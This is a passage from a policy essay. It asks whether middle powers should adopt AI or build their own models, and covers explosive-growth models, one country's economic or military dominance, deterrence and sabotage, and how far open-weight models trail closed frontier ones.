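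Research has its own bottlenecks. Good ideas may be running out, and greater intelligence would not create more of them to find. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that a project can make good use of only a limited number of researchers at once, so a millionfold increase in AI researchers would speed it up by far less than a millionfold. The article still predicts that automated research will cause a technological explosion, but later than standard models suggest.

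### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the best-known attempt to combine the economics of AI with its engineering. In this model, spending on chips and research increases the computing power available to AI. More computing power lets AI do more kinds of tasks and supplies more "digital workers" for each one. The extra output then funds further spending on AI.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent requires AI to automate 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. They also tested more pessimistic assumptions, in which investors doubted that AI would work, developers could not capture the full value of their research, and displaced workers never found other jobs. Growth still reached 12 per cent once AI had automated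 40 per cent of tasks. They conclude that economists overrate bottlenecks.

Part of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti comes from different values of σ. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, twice theirs. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, that value would make infinitely productive cognitive work raise GDP by more than 80 per cent, rather than less than 20 per cent. The comparison is rough because GATE applies its setting only to tasks that people do now. Potlogea and Ho also find that much tighter bottlenecks usually do not prevent rapid growth, so something else must be driving their results.

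In the GATE model, a planner chooses investment to maximise the world's long-run consumption, and would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025. The default version also has the world economy growing by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They treat the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. A simpler explanation may be that GATE leaves out something important, which they admit is possible. It does not model the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, or the robots needed for manual work. It is therefore more useful for showing that partial automation might be enough for explosive growth than for predicting dates.

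Economists who take AI very seriously can still expect fairly modest growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 or 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They quote higher figures from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who speaks of growth of 10 to 15 per cent, and from an Anthropic researcher, who tells people to plan for the economy to double in a year in the 2030s. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on American productivity so far appears small.

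A finance ministry cannot rule out explosive growth on this evidence, but should not count on it either. The models are also little help in predicting which countries would be left behind, because GATE treats the world as a single economy and Jones and Tonetti study only the United States.

### How a lead could widen by itself

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. That would be an economic route to a decisive strategic advantage. He describes the piece as speculative.

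Steady growth would not produce this result. By Davidson's figures the American economy is eight times the size of the British one, and if both grow at 2 per cent it will still be eight times as large in a century. Accelerating growth is different, and Davidson illustrates it with a formula:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

A country's growth rate equals k times its current output, where k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth, so doubling output also doubles the growth rate. If the country starts with output Y0, its output becomes infinite at time t = 1/(k × Y0), which comes sooner for a country that starts out larger.

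Suppose that a leader starts with an output of 8 and a follower with an output of 1, that both have the same k, and that k is set so that the leader's output becomes infinite in year 40. In year 36, the leader's k × Y0 × t is 0.9, so its output is 8/(1 − 0.9), or 80. The follower started with an eighth of the leader's output, so its k × Y0 × t is only 0.1125, and its output is 1/(1 − 0.1125), or about 1.13. The leader's output has gone from 8 times the follower's to about 71 times.

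| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 16 | 1.07 | 15 | 5% |
| 36 | 80 | 1.13 | 71 | 25% |
| 39.6 | 800 | 1.14 | 701 | 250% |

In this example, the follower has the same technology and the same k as the leader, but its explosion would not come until year 320.

In the formula, a country grows faster if its total economy is larger, not if it is richer per person or has better AI, and each country is isolated from the others. This describes today's world poorly. Denmark's economy is a tiny fraction of the size of America's, but its growth rate is not proportionally lower, because Danes use ideas and machines from everywhere. Davidson accepts that the isolation is unrealistic and uses this version only as a starting point.

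The formula also assumes very strong feedback. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of feedback in a number, Φ, and growth explodes when Φ is above 1. Davidson's formula corresponds to a Φ of 2, close to their figure of 2.06 for a future in which all machines improve like computers. But if AI continues the historical pattern of American business, Φ is 0.95, and size alone would not give the leader a growing advantage. Weak links delay the explosion even when feedback is strong. With Φ at 2.06, a simple formula like Davidson's puts the explosion 23 years away, while the full model puts it about 40 years away.

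### Trade, supply chains, copying and precedent

If countries trade freely, what matters is the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson replies that the leader would need more than half of world output to pull away, and that AI might get it there. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. That figure works if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, since a share of a quarter cannot itself rise eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so Japan and the UK might be inside the bloc that pulls away.

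No country is self-sufficient, either. Making advanced chips takes many steps in many countries, including machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get a trade deal that preserved its lead. This argument seems incomplete, because the losses might not be equal. A leader without ASML's machines would struggle to make more of the chips its growth would depend on.

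Davidson considers copying a much more serious problem for the argument. Followers can often skip the hard work of discovering a technology, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. AI companies already reveal a lot about their technology. Davidson notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on American training methods for its R1 model, and that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Foreign customers can also distil the models they rent, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

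Copying would narrow the gap in the worked example. Suppose the follower does everything the leader does, but a year later and at an eighth of the scale. The leader is then 10 times as large as the follower in year 36, instead of 71 times, and 28 times as large in year 39.6, instead of 701 times.

The gap still widens in that example because copying does not get any faster. If human engineers in Stuttgart need a year to understand an American robot, the robot may be obsolete by the time they can build one. With AI nearly as good as the leader's, they might need only a few weeks. Access to good AI would therefore let a country copy everything else. Aghion and colleagues suggested early on that AI might automate imitation and still widen the gap between countries, because poorer ones could not afford the machines. They also thought that inventors who feared instant imitation might stop publishing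 patents and rely on secrecy. Japan can afford the machines, so its main risk is that nobody will sell it any.

Davidson thinks a leading country would need a large government effort to stop the copying. It would have to forbid its companies from profitable sales abroad, accept lower output at home, and risk losing customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson thinks this could happen if a small group seized power in the United States, or if the United States and its allies acted together against authoritarian countries. Export controls on AI chips are already a step towards such joint action.

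A bloc might also hesitate to pull away because its members could later do the same to each other. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson answers that the members might accept the risk, share an ideology that holds them together, or use AI to make promises they cannot break. Davidson adds that a single country has a government that can stop part of it from splitting off, and finds the points about ideology and government the most convincing. The point about government is sound, but it does not protect the junior members of an alliance. If the United States had just shut half the world out of the AI economy, Japan and Britain would have good reason to worry that they could be next.

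Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to block the spread of technology. He does not know whether it would try. He adds that a country far enough ahead might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space.

### Who would keep the gains

American AI could produce things abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Davidson expects American AI systems to instruct workers in German factories on how to build robots with German machines. Those robots would then build the next generation there.

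In its 2026 post on middle powers, Forethought argues that the gains for countries like Germany depend on two conditions. AI companies must fail to capture most of the value of AI, and most of that value must arise outside the United States. Forethought is hopeful about the first condition, partly because producers of earlier general-purpose technologies often kept only a small share of the value. Yet it also warns that the United States could end up with 99 per cent of world output. These two views are hard to reconcile unless other countries lose access to the best AI.

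Spending on AI already benefits foreign suppliers. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the boom in data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Carollo and colleagues report rising prices for memory chips, a market that Korean companies dominate. But this spending is on building AI, so it is little evidence of who will profit from using it. Investors evidently expect someone to make large profits, and Furman finds that the rise in share prices has added about as much to American GDP as the data centres have.

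How much Germany gains from adopting AI could depend on whether more than one company sells it. Suppose the best AI saves a German factory €100 million a year and costs €10 million a year to run. If several companies sell similar models, competition pushes the price towards €10 million and the factory keeps nearly €90 million. A monopolist could charge almost €100 million and leave the factory with almost nothing. The factory's output would still count towards German GDP, but most of the gain from the AI would go to the seller's shareholders.

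The factory is in a stronger position if it has a decent alternative. Suppose an open-weight model would save it €70 million and cost €10 million to run. The factory could then gain €60 million without the monopolist, who could charge no more than €40 million. If the best AI improved so quickly that the open model offered only a fifth of the best AI's savings, the monopolist could charge up to €90 million. How the gains are divided therefore depends on the frontier premium as well as the number of sellers.

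Several companies sell comparable models today, but this may not last. Davidson describes how one company could gain a monopoly by automating its research first and then buying up most of the world's computing power, or by lobbying for favourable rules. It might even try to own the factories. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before its rivals catch up. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion. He has since become less confident in this argument, because AI could improve a great deal further before the rivals caught up, but he still thinks it unlikely that one company could outgrow the world. However, a monopolist would not need to grow nearly that large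 to take most of the gains from a German factory.

The weak links that slow growth also affect how income is divided. In one version of Aghion and colleagues' model, workers continue to earn about two-thirds of all income even as machines take over almost every task, because the few tasks that still need people are scarce and expensive. If machines learn those tasks too, growth can explode, but skilled workers lose bargaining power. Jones and Tonetti find that all income goes to the owners of capital once machines can do everything. The argument that complementary inputs will protect middle powers is therefore weakest when growth is fastest, because a middle power could no longer rely on its people's skills. It could still prosper from the robots within its borders if its citizens owned them or its government could tax them.

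### When explosive growth defeats adoption-first

Fast growth makes it more important to adopt AI quickly. If a country is always one year behind the leader in using AI, and the leader grows by 3 per cent a year, the country's output is about 3 per cent lower than it would be without the delay. The same delay lowers output by 23 per cent if the leader grows by 30 per cent a year, and by half if the leader's output doubles every year. As long as the best models are for sale at a tolerable price, explosive growth alone is a reason for a country to spend more on adoption, but no particular reason to train its own model.

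The economy could probably bear blocked diffusion alone. A country that had to use last year's models while the world grew at 3 or 4 per cent would lose some income each year but have time to find other suppliers. Adoption-first fails when diffusion is blocked and growth is explosive, because the country cannot buy the newest models and loses more income each year without them.

A leader could also block diffusion selectively. It might keep selling AI for office work but let only its own companies use the models that design robots, chips and factories. Germany could then have AI in every ministry and law firm, score well on measures of adoption, and still fall behind, because the fastest growth would come from machines that build other machines. A government with an adoption-first strategy should therefore pay particular attention to whether its engineers and manufacturers can use the best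 models for research and production.

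## Decisive advantage and permanent loss

A country that falls behind economically may still be able to govern itself. The objection to adoption-first strategy is stronger if the leading country in AI could also tell every other country what to do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to allow "complete world domination", as Tom Davidson quotes it in his Forethought article.

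In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale finds Bostrom's definition too broad to apply and proposes that the leader must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly be willing to do so. Bostrom deliberately left willingness out. A democratic government would not release a pathogen that killed 99 per cent of humanity, so by pimpale's standard such a weapon would give it no decisive advantage, though it might give one to a terrorist group. Counting willingness makes sense in a forecast, but Canada's defence planners can rely on it less, because an election could change an American government's intentions without changing its capabilities.

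Both definitions also set too high a bar for a middle power's purposes, because they concern domination of the whole world, including China and Russia. The United States might be able to dominate Canada even if it could not dominate China.

### What each route to dominance requires

A leader might turn better AI into dominance through military force, cyberattacks or economic size. The routes differ in how long the lead would have to last.

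| Route | What the leader must do | How long its lead must last |
|---|---|---|
| Military superiority | Destroy, block or survive its rivals' nuclear weapons | Probably years, while it builds and deploys new weapons |
| Cyber superiority | Disable its rivals' systems and follow up before they recover | Perhaps days for the attack, but longer to prepare the follow-up |
| Economic size | Pass half of world output and stop others from copying its technology | Years of very fast growth, or decades of slower growth |

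Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to military dominance. In pimpale's analysis, deterrence works if a country's leaders are able and willing to retaliate, enough of their weapons survive a first attack, and the retaliation would hurt the attacker. A country leading in AI would have to remove at least one of these conditions, perhaps by killing its rival's leaders, finding all its rival's submarines or building a nearly perfect missile defence.

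The United States once had a lead of roughly this kind. By pimpale's account, from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s it was the only country with practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up, but the idea never went further than a strategy exercise. Eisenhower objected that there were not enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets. The lead lasted several years but did not bring world domination, partly because the United States did not want to use it.

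A cyberattack needs no new factories, so a much shorter lead might be enough, but the effects may not last. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that a rival would eventually restore its failed command and communications systems. The attacker would have to bomb the rival's nuclear forces or overthrow its government before then. A leading country that could disable enemy systems while keeping intruders out of its own might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while, though Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides could penetrate each other's systems, neither could trust a complicated operation to work, which might make both more cautious.

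On Davidson's economic route, a leader that began with half of world output and doubled its output every year would pass 99 per cent of the total within seven years if everyone else's output stayed flat. Even then, it might not be able to make other states obey. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. The United States, despite its far larger arsenal, has not persuaded North Korea to stop developing them.

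### Three different losses

Warnings about falling behind tend to conflate three losses: a smaller share of world output, lower absolute income, and less control over the country's own affairs. It helps to separate them because a country can suffer one without another. North Korea, which few middle powers would want to imitate, has kept control of its own affairs but remained very poor.

Suppose a middle power with 3 per cent of world output grows by 5 per cent a year for 20 years while everyone else grows by 20 per cent. Its output rises to about 2.7 times its former level, but its share of the world total falls to about 0.2 per cent. Its citizens can buy more of almost everything except goods in limited supply, such as oil and copper, for which they must bid against much richer foreigners. Britain went through a mild version of this after 1870, when its share of world output shrank for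 generations while most British people became far better off.

A country's absolute income could fall if its exporters lost customers to automated foreign factories while richer countries bid up the price of its imports. Faster adoption would help the exporters compete, but it would help the country less if AI replaced most workers and the income they had earned went to the AI's owners. The Japanese government, for example, might find it hard to tax owners who lived in California, and rapid adoption would bring that problem on sooner.

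A country could also become rich while losing the ability to refuse the leading power anything. Imagine that Korea buys all its advanced AI from one American company and that, after 20 years, the average Korean earns five times as much as before. American models schedule operations in Korean hospitals, balance the power grid and help to run the air defences. The US government then asks Korea to stop selling memory chips to China. A year later it wants changes to Korean privacy law, and after that a say in who becomes defence minister. Korea has the legal right to refuse, but it could then lose the AI on which most of its income depends, so it agrees each time. Adoption-first strategy would still look very successful if judged by GDP alone.

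Negele and colleagues describe a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which the makers influence other countries' growth by deciding who gets access to AGI and on what terms. The better Korea is at adopting AI, the more it stands to lose by refusing those terms.

A country can depend on another without always obeying it. Japan has relied on the United States for its defence since the Second World War, and has grown rich and run most of its own affairs. But American financial pressure forced Britain to withdraw its troops from Suez in 1956, even though Britain had nuclear weapons by then. Fearon claims only that nuclear weapons let a country resist coercion over truly vital interests, and most of the requests in the Korean example would not threaten such interests.

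### Whether a lead could become permanent

A loss can be very large without being permanent. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly with the help of spies, and other countries copied Britain's machines. Explosive growth would not necessarily make a lead permanent. Davidson expects that even a country with 90 per cent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and that other countries would then catch up. A middle power might lose several decades of income and influence, which would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but the country could recover by their grandchildren's time.

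A country that leads in AI could also waste its advantage. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), from RAND, describes AI competition partly as a marathon to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that built the best models first but handled accidents badly could fall behind a more careful one.

So anyone who predicts permanent loss has to explain what would stop other countries from catching up, as they usually do. The leader might, for example, use its temporary advantage to forbid it, as in pimpale's definition. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that institutions enforced by AGI could have extremely lasting effects. Human regimes change partly because rulers die and officials lose faith in the cause. AI systems that faithfully enforced a ban on foreign chip factories might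 keep doing so long after the people who wrote the ban had died.

Davidson suggests that a country could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest would have far more energy than all of today's economies use. If the United States had 90 per cent of world output, it might claim 90 per cent of the solar system's energy and materials. Even if Japan later learned to build equally good machines, the United States would have nine times as much energy to run them as all other countries combined.

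In that example the United States claims space in proportion to its economy, which only preserves the dominance it already has. To gain dominance through space, a country with perhaps 60 per cent of world output would have to seize nearly all of it. Davidson does not know whether it could. Other countries might anticipate this and try to prevent it, unless the leading country could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty.

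The essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever starts building in space first would have a large advantage. A country would launch solar collectors to power asteroid mining, then use the mined material to make more collectors. After four years it would have about 80 times its original collecting area, and a rival starting then would need $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. Japan or Germany could find $40 billion if its independence were at stake, but the essay argues that making and launching so many collectors might take too long. It also suggests that the leader could place its collectors closer to the sun and shade everyone else's. These are guesses about machines that nobody has built, and the essay acknowledges that its estimate of construction time is subjective. Davidson responded in the comments that growth on Earth might decide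 who dominates before anyone builds much in space.

The leader might also stop others from leaving Earth. In a discussion published by Forethought, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack consider whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space, since the American company SpaceX may give the country about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once the Starship rocket is flying. Deliberately filling orbits with debris looks like a poor method. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* finds that rivals could shield their rockets, which would add a large but manageable amount of weight, but it also notes that there may be much better ways to block launches.

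Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes delaying large-scale extraction in space and restricting claims on resources there. Middle powers could start negotiating such limits now, before any country can take much. They would need diplomats and allies, and a frontier model would not help much. But a country with a decisive advantage could ignore any resulting treaty.

### What might prevent domination

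Fearon gives the most detailed argument that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. To overcome deterrence, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that remained. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If a strike had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, it would destroy them all only about 13 per cent of the time.

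The rival would also adapt. It could add decoys, cut its weapons off from outside networks, or keep missile submarines in lakes, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. It could get around a perfect missile defence by smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon admits to having no answer if AI could control people's minds, but regards this as fanciful.

Some people who take superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) seriously think this underestimates it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the ability to keep inventing and deploying new weapons faster than anyone else would matter more than any single weapon. If only one country had superintelligence, it might then undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon replies that people can't usefully discuss policy if they can credit AI with any power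 that physics allows. He is more convincing about the early years of a lead, when rivals still have time to add submarines and decoys, than about a leader whose technology is decades ahead.

Even if Fearon is right, the argument applies to only some middle powers. The UK has its own nuclear weapons, but Japan, Korea and Canada rely on an American promise to defend them, which is little use if the country they fear is the United States. Fearon accepts that AGI could make armies better at taking territory from countries without nuclear weapons, and compares this to Azerbaijan's use of drones to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Taken literally, the argument gives Korea a better reason to build nuclear weapons than a frontier model, though Korean nuclear weapons would create their own dangers.

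Close competition between the superpowers could also prevent domination. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could get far enough ahead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that fully automated AI research could suddenly leave its rival behind. That depends on takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence. pimpale estimates that this would take current language models months or years, in which case several projects might advance together.

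Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have the process taking months to years, which they argue would give rivals time to interfere. It would also give rivals some time to catch up. But a close race would mainly protect the countries in it, because the United States and China could limit each other's power while each dominated the smaller countries that depended on its AI.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems about to give one country control of superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Advanced AI projects are vulnerable to all of this today because their data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, and most companies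 have weak security. If every government expected sabotage, none would gain much by racing ahead.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a standoff of this kind would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and could stop it. Both conditions are doubtful. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that governments could miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project by mistake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that developers may learn to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, which would leave missiles as the only threat and make the standoff dangerously unstable. Another objection is that a government would lose its project whether it obeyed the threat or defied it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the project, because the government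 would have to spend heavily on protecting it.

The incentive to sabotage could be strong even if both sides would be better off without it. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the race between the United States and China as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Their economies grow most if both cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. To avoid this outcome, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

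Sabotage could harm adopters even if it prevents domination. An attack on an American data centre could also shut down the Japanese hospitals and banks that use it. A middle power that hosts American data centres in return for guaranteed access might be putting targets on its own soil. Clancy and Naugle (2026) note in *AI Sovereignty* that data centres are already military targets, citing Iran's use of drones against them.

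Turning better AI into military force may also take a long time. An AI might design a drone swarm in an afternoon, but people would still have to build the factories, agree on who pays, train the troops and change how the army fights. Fearon thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry radically more productive, which depends on politics as well as AI. The delay would give other countries time to respond, except to cyberattacks.

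Negele and colleagues, whose review for RAND Europe draws on about 300 sources, find nearly all of this contested. People who think AGI would be militarily decisive point to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technologically superior coalition quickly crushed what was then the world's fourth-largest army. Critics answer that Iraq also had poor training, weak command, low morale and no allies. Analysts disagree even about whether AGI would make nuclear deterrence more or less stable. They conclude that nobody should treat explosive growth or a military upheaval as inevitable, but that Europe would be unwise to dismiss either. The evidence is mostly analogies and theory, so more reading is unlikely to settle the matter.

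A government that believes its rival will soon gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first, even if the belief is wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) therefore want the United States to concentrate on making its AI industry more resilient and on countering AI-enabled weapons, rather than on winning an all-out race. Smaller countries could do some of the same work, for example by protecting their power grids and communications.

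### Whether a weaker national model would protect anyone

Even if the pessimists are right that the leader in AI could dominate the world, that danger would justify Korea or Canada having its own model only if the model it could actually build would prevent the domination.

A Canadian model probably would not protect Canada against military force. Clancy and Naugle compare generations of AI with generations of fighter aircraft. An air force with a few fifth-generation fighters would do well against a larger one that flew mostly second-generation fighters. A Canadian model that was well behind the best American one might be as little use as the older fighters. If American AI could disarm Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads, a weaker Canadian model would not stop it. If American AI could not disarm Russia, Russia would be safe because of its warheads, which Canada does not have.

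A weaker model has better uses. Canadian engineers could use it to find and fix flaws in Canada's software, though an attacker with a better model might find flaws they missed. If the leader stopped selling AI abroad, even second-rate AI would help other countries copy the leader's machines. Both uses would reduce the damage, but neither would give a country much hope of resisting a leader strong enough to dominate everyone.

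A fallback model would help Korea most in the scenario where it is rich but cannot refuse Washington anything. Clancy and Naugle observe that a country that buys fighter jets it cannot build will always depend on a foreign partner. If Korea had a model that could keep its hospitals and power grid running, even rather badly, refusing Washington would do it less harm. That is a good reason to have a fallback, but not necessarily to train one. An open-weight model already running on Korean computers might serve almost as well.

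## Whether adopters can count on access to the best models

If Korea lost access to American AI, its hospitals and banks would have to switch to an open-weight model. The harm would depend on how much worse that model was at their work (the frontier premium). This premium varies widely between kinds of work, so a country could do without the best models in its tax offices but badly need them for its cyber defences.

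### When a good-enough model will do

For much office work, a model that is good enough is nearly as useful as a better one. A council officer who needs a clear letter about a parking permit, for example, gains little from a more capable model. ORF Middle East, a think tank, judges that Chinese open-weight models can already handle most business work. They are also much cheaper. At their release in April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 models cost about a seventh as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

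Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates which tasks open and closed models can do, based on how long each task would take a person. Open models have trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months, and the length of task that closed models can manage has doubled every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore manage tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model can do jobs of under eight hours, while jobs of eight to twelve hours need a closed model until open models catch up four months later. This overstates what both kinds can do reliably, because the twelve-hour figure describes tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed only half the time, a success rate too low for work such as payroll.

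A good-enough model may fail when an opponent has a better one. Suppose a bank's software has 20 serious flaws, and the bank's model finds 18 of them, which the bank fixes. An attacker with the same model would find only those 18, but one with a model that finds all 20 could exploit the remaining two. Similarly, if a Japanese and an American company are trying to patent the same drug, a better model that gets the American company there a month earlier could win it the whole market.

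Open-weight models were still far behind the best closed models in cyberattack skills in July 2026, when two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the model was given 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws on average. It did better against a simulated company network, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

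The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance. A Japanese bank with a normal subscription therefore gets a smaller advantage from frontier models in cyber defence than these results suggest. The advantage is larger for the few organisations that can use a less restricted version.

Attackers don't always need the best model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A hospital that takes two months to install updates would probably gain more by installing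 them sooner than by using a better model.

### How far open-weight models trail

The usual way to measure the lag is to count the days since a public closed model first matched an open model's score. Raschka used this method to calculate a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026, when Kimi scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

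This method can hide a sudden jump at the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that the best open model in mid-June scored 51 on a different index, a level that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. The newly launched Claude Fable 5 scored 60, but the lag would still have been 3.4 months if it had scored 90. The lag therefore measures how long ago a closed model reached the open model's level, not how long an adopter will have to wait for an open model as good as today's best.

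The lag has fluctuated since the start of 2025. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or 7 points on its index, that October, and at four months, or 8 points, for the first part of 2026. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By 1 September the gap had narrowed to 5 points, according to Mozilla.

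Trend lines have been a poor guide to when open models will catch up. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to one popular index in June and projected that open models would draw level on 3 December 2026, while warning against believing it. On that day, Raschka found them 93 days behind on a related index. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag was just under five months and had barely changed.

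Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A leading company jumps ahead by discovering something important, such as how to train models to reason, and its competitors then work out what it did and copy it. They count three such eras and find that open models caught up with each era's first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era. This is encouraging for adopters, but three eras are weak evidence of a trend.

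Open models tend to do worse on specialised or independent tests than on general indices. CAISI placed DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, ORF Middle East reports, and open models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found GLM-5.3 to be the best open model. Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble well-known tests, so the general indices may understate how far followers lag.

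| Date | Source and test | Lag of best open model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, general index | 3 months | 7 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI, general index | 4 months | 8 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months | 9 |
| August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months | Not given |
| October 2026 | Barry, Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Not given |
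| December 2026 | Raschka, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months | 31 |

The indices use different scales, so a gap of 31 points on one may be no larger than a gap of 9 on another. A finance ministry could reasonably assume open models are three to five months behind for general work, but a cyber-defence agency should allow for six months or more.

An open model is also only useful to a country that can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it needs many advanced chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries.

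### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it set up Project Glasswing, which let 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations use Mythos to repair their own systems. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) records that the UK's AI Security Institute also received access and that Anthropic later offered the EU access. OpenAI restricted its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, but gave the European Commission access.

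Most middle powers had no access to Anthropic's Mythos. Germany's central bank publicly asked for European access, and India's finance minister called an emergency meeting with the central bank and others. In May a Singaporean minister told parliament not to assume the country would always get frontier models early. Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, but the White House blocked the plan, according to ORF Middle East. Officials cited national security and a shortage of compute.

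President Trump then signed an executive order on 2 June that asked AI companies to voluntarily let government agencies test powerful new models for up to 30 days before release.

### The June 2026 suspension

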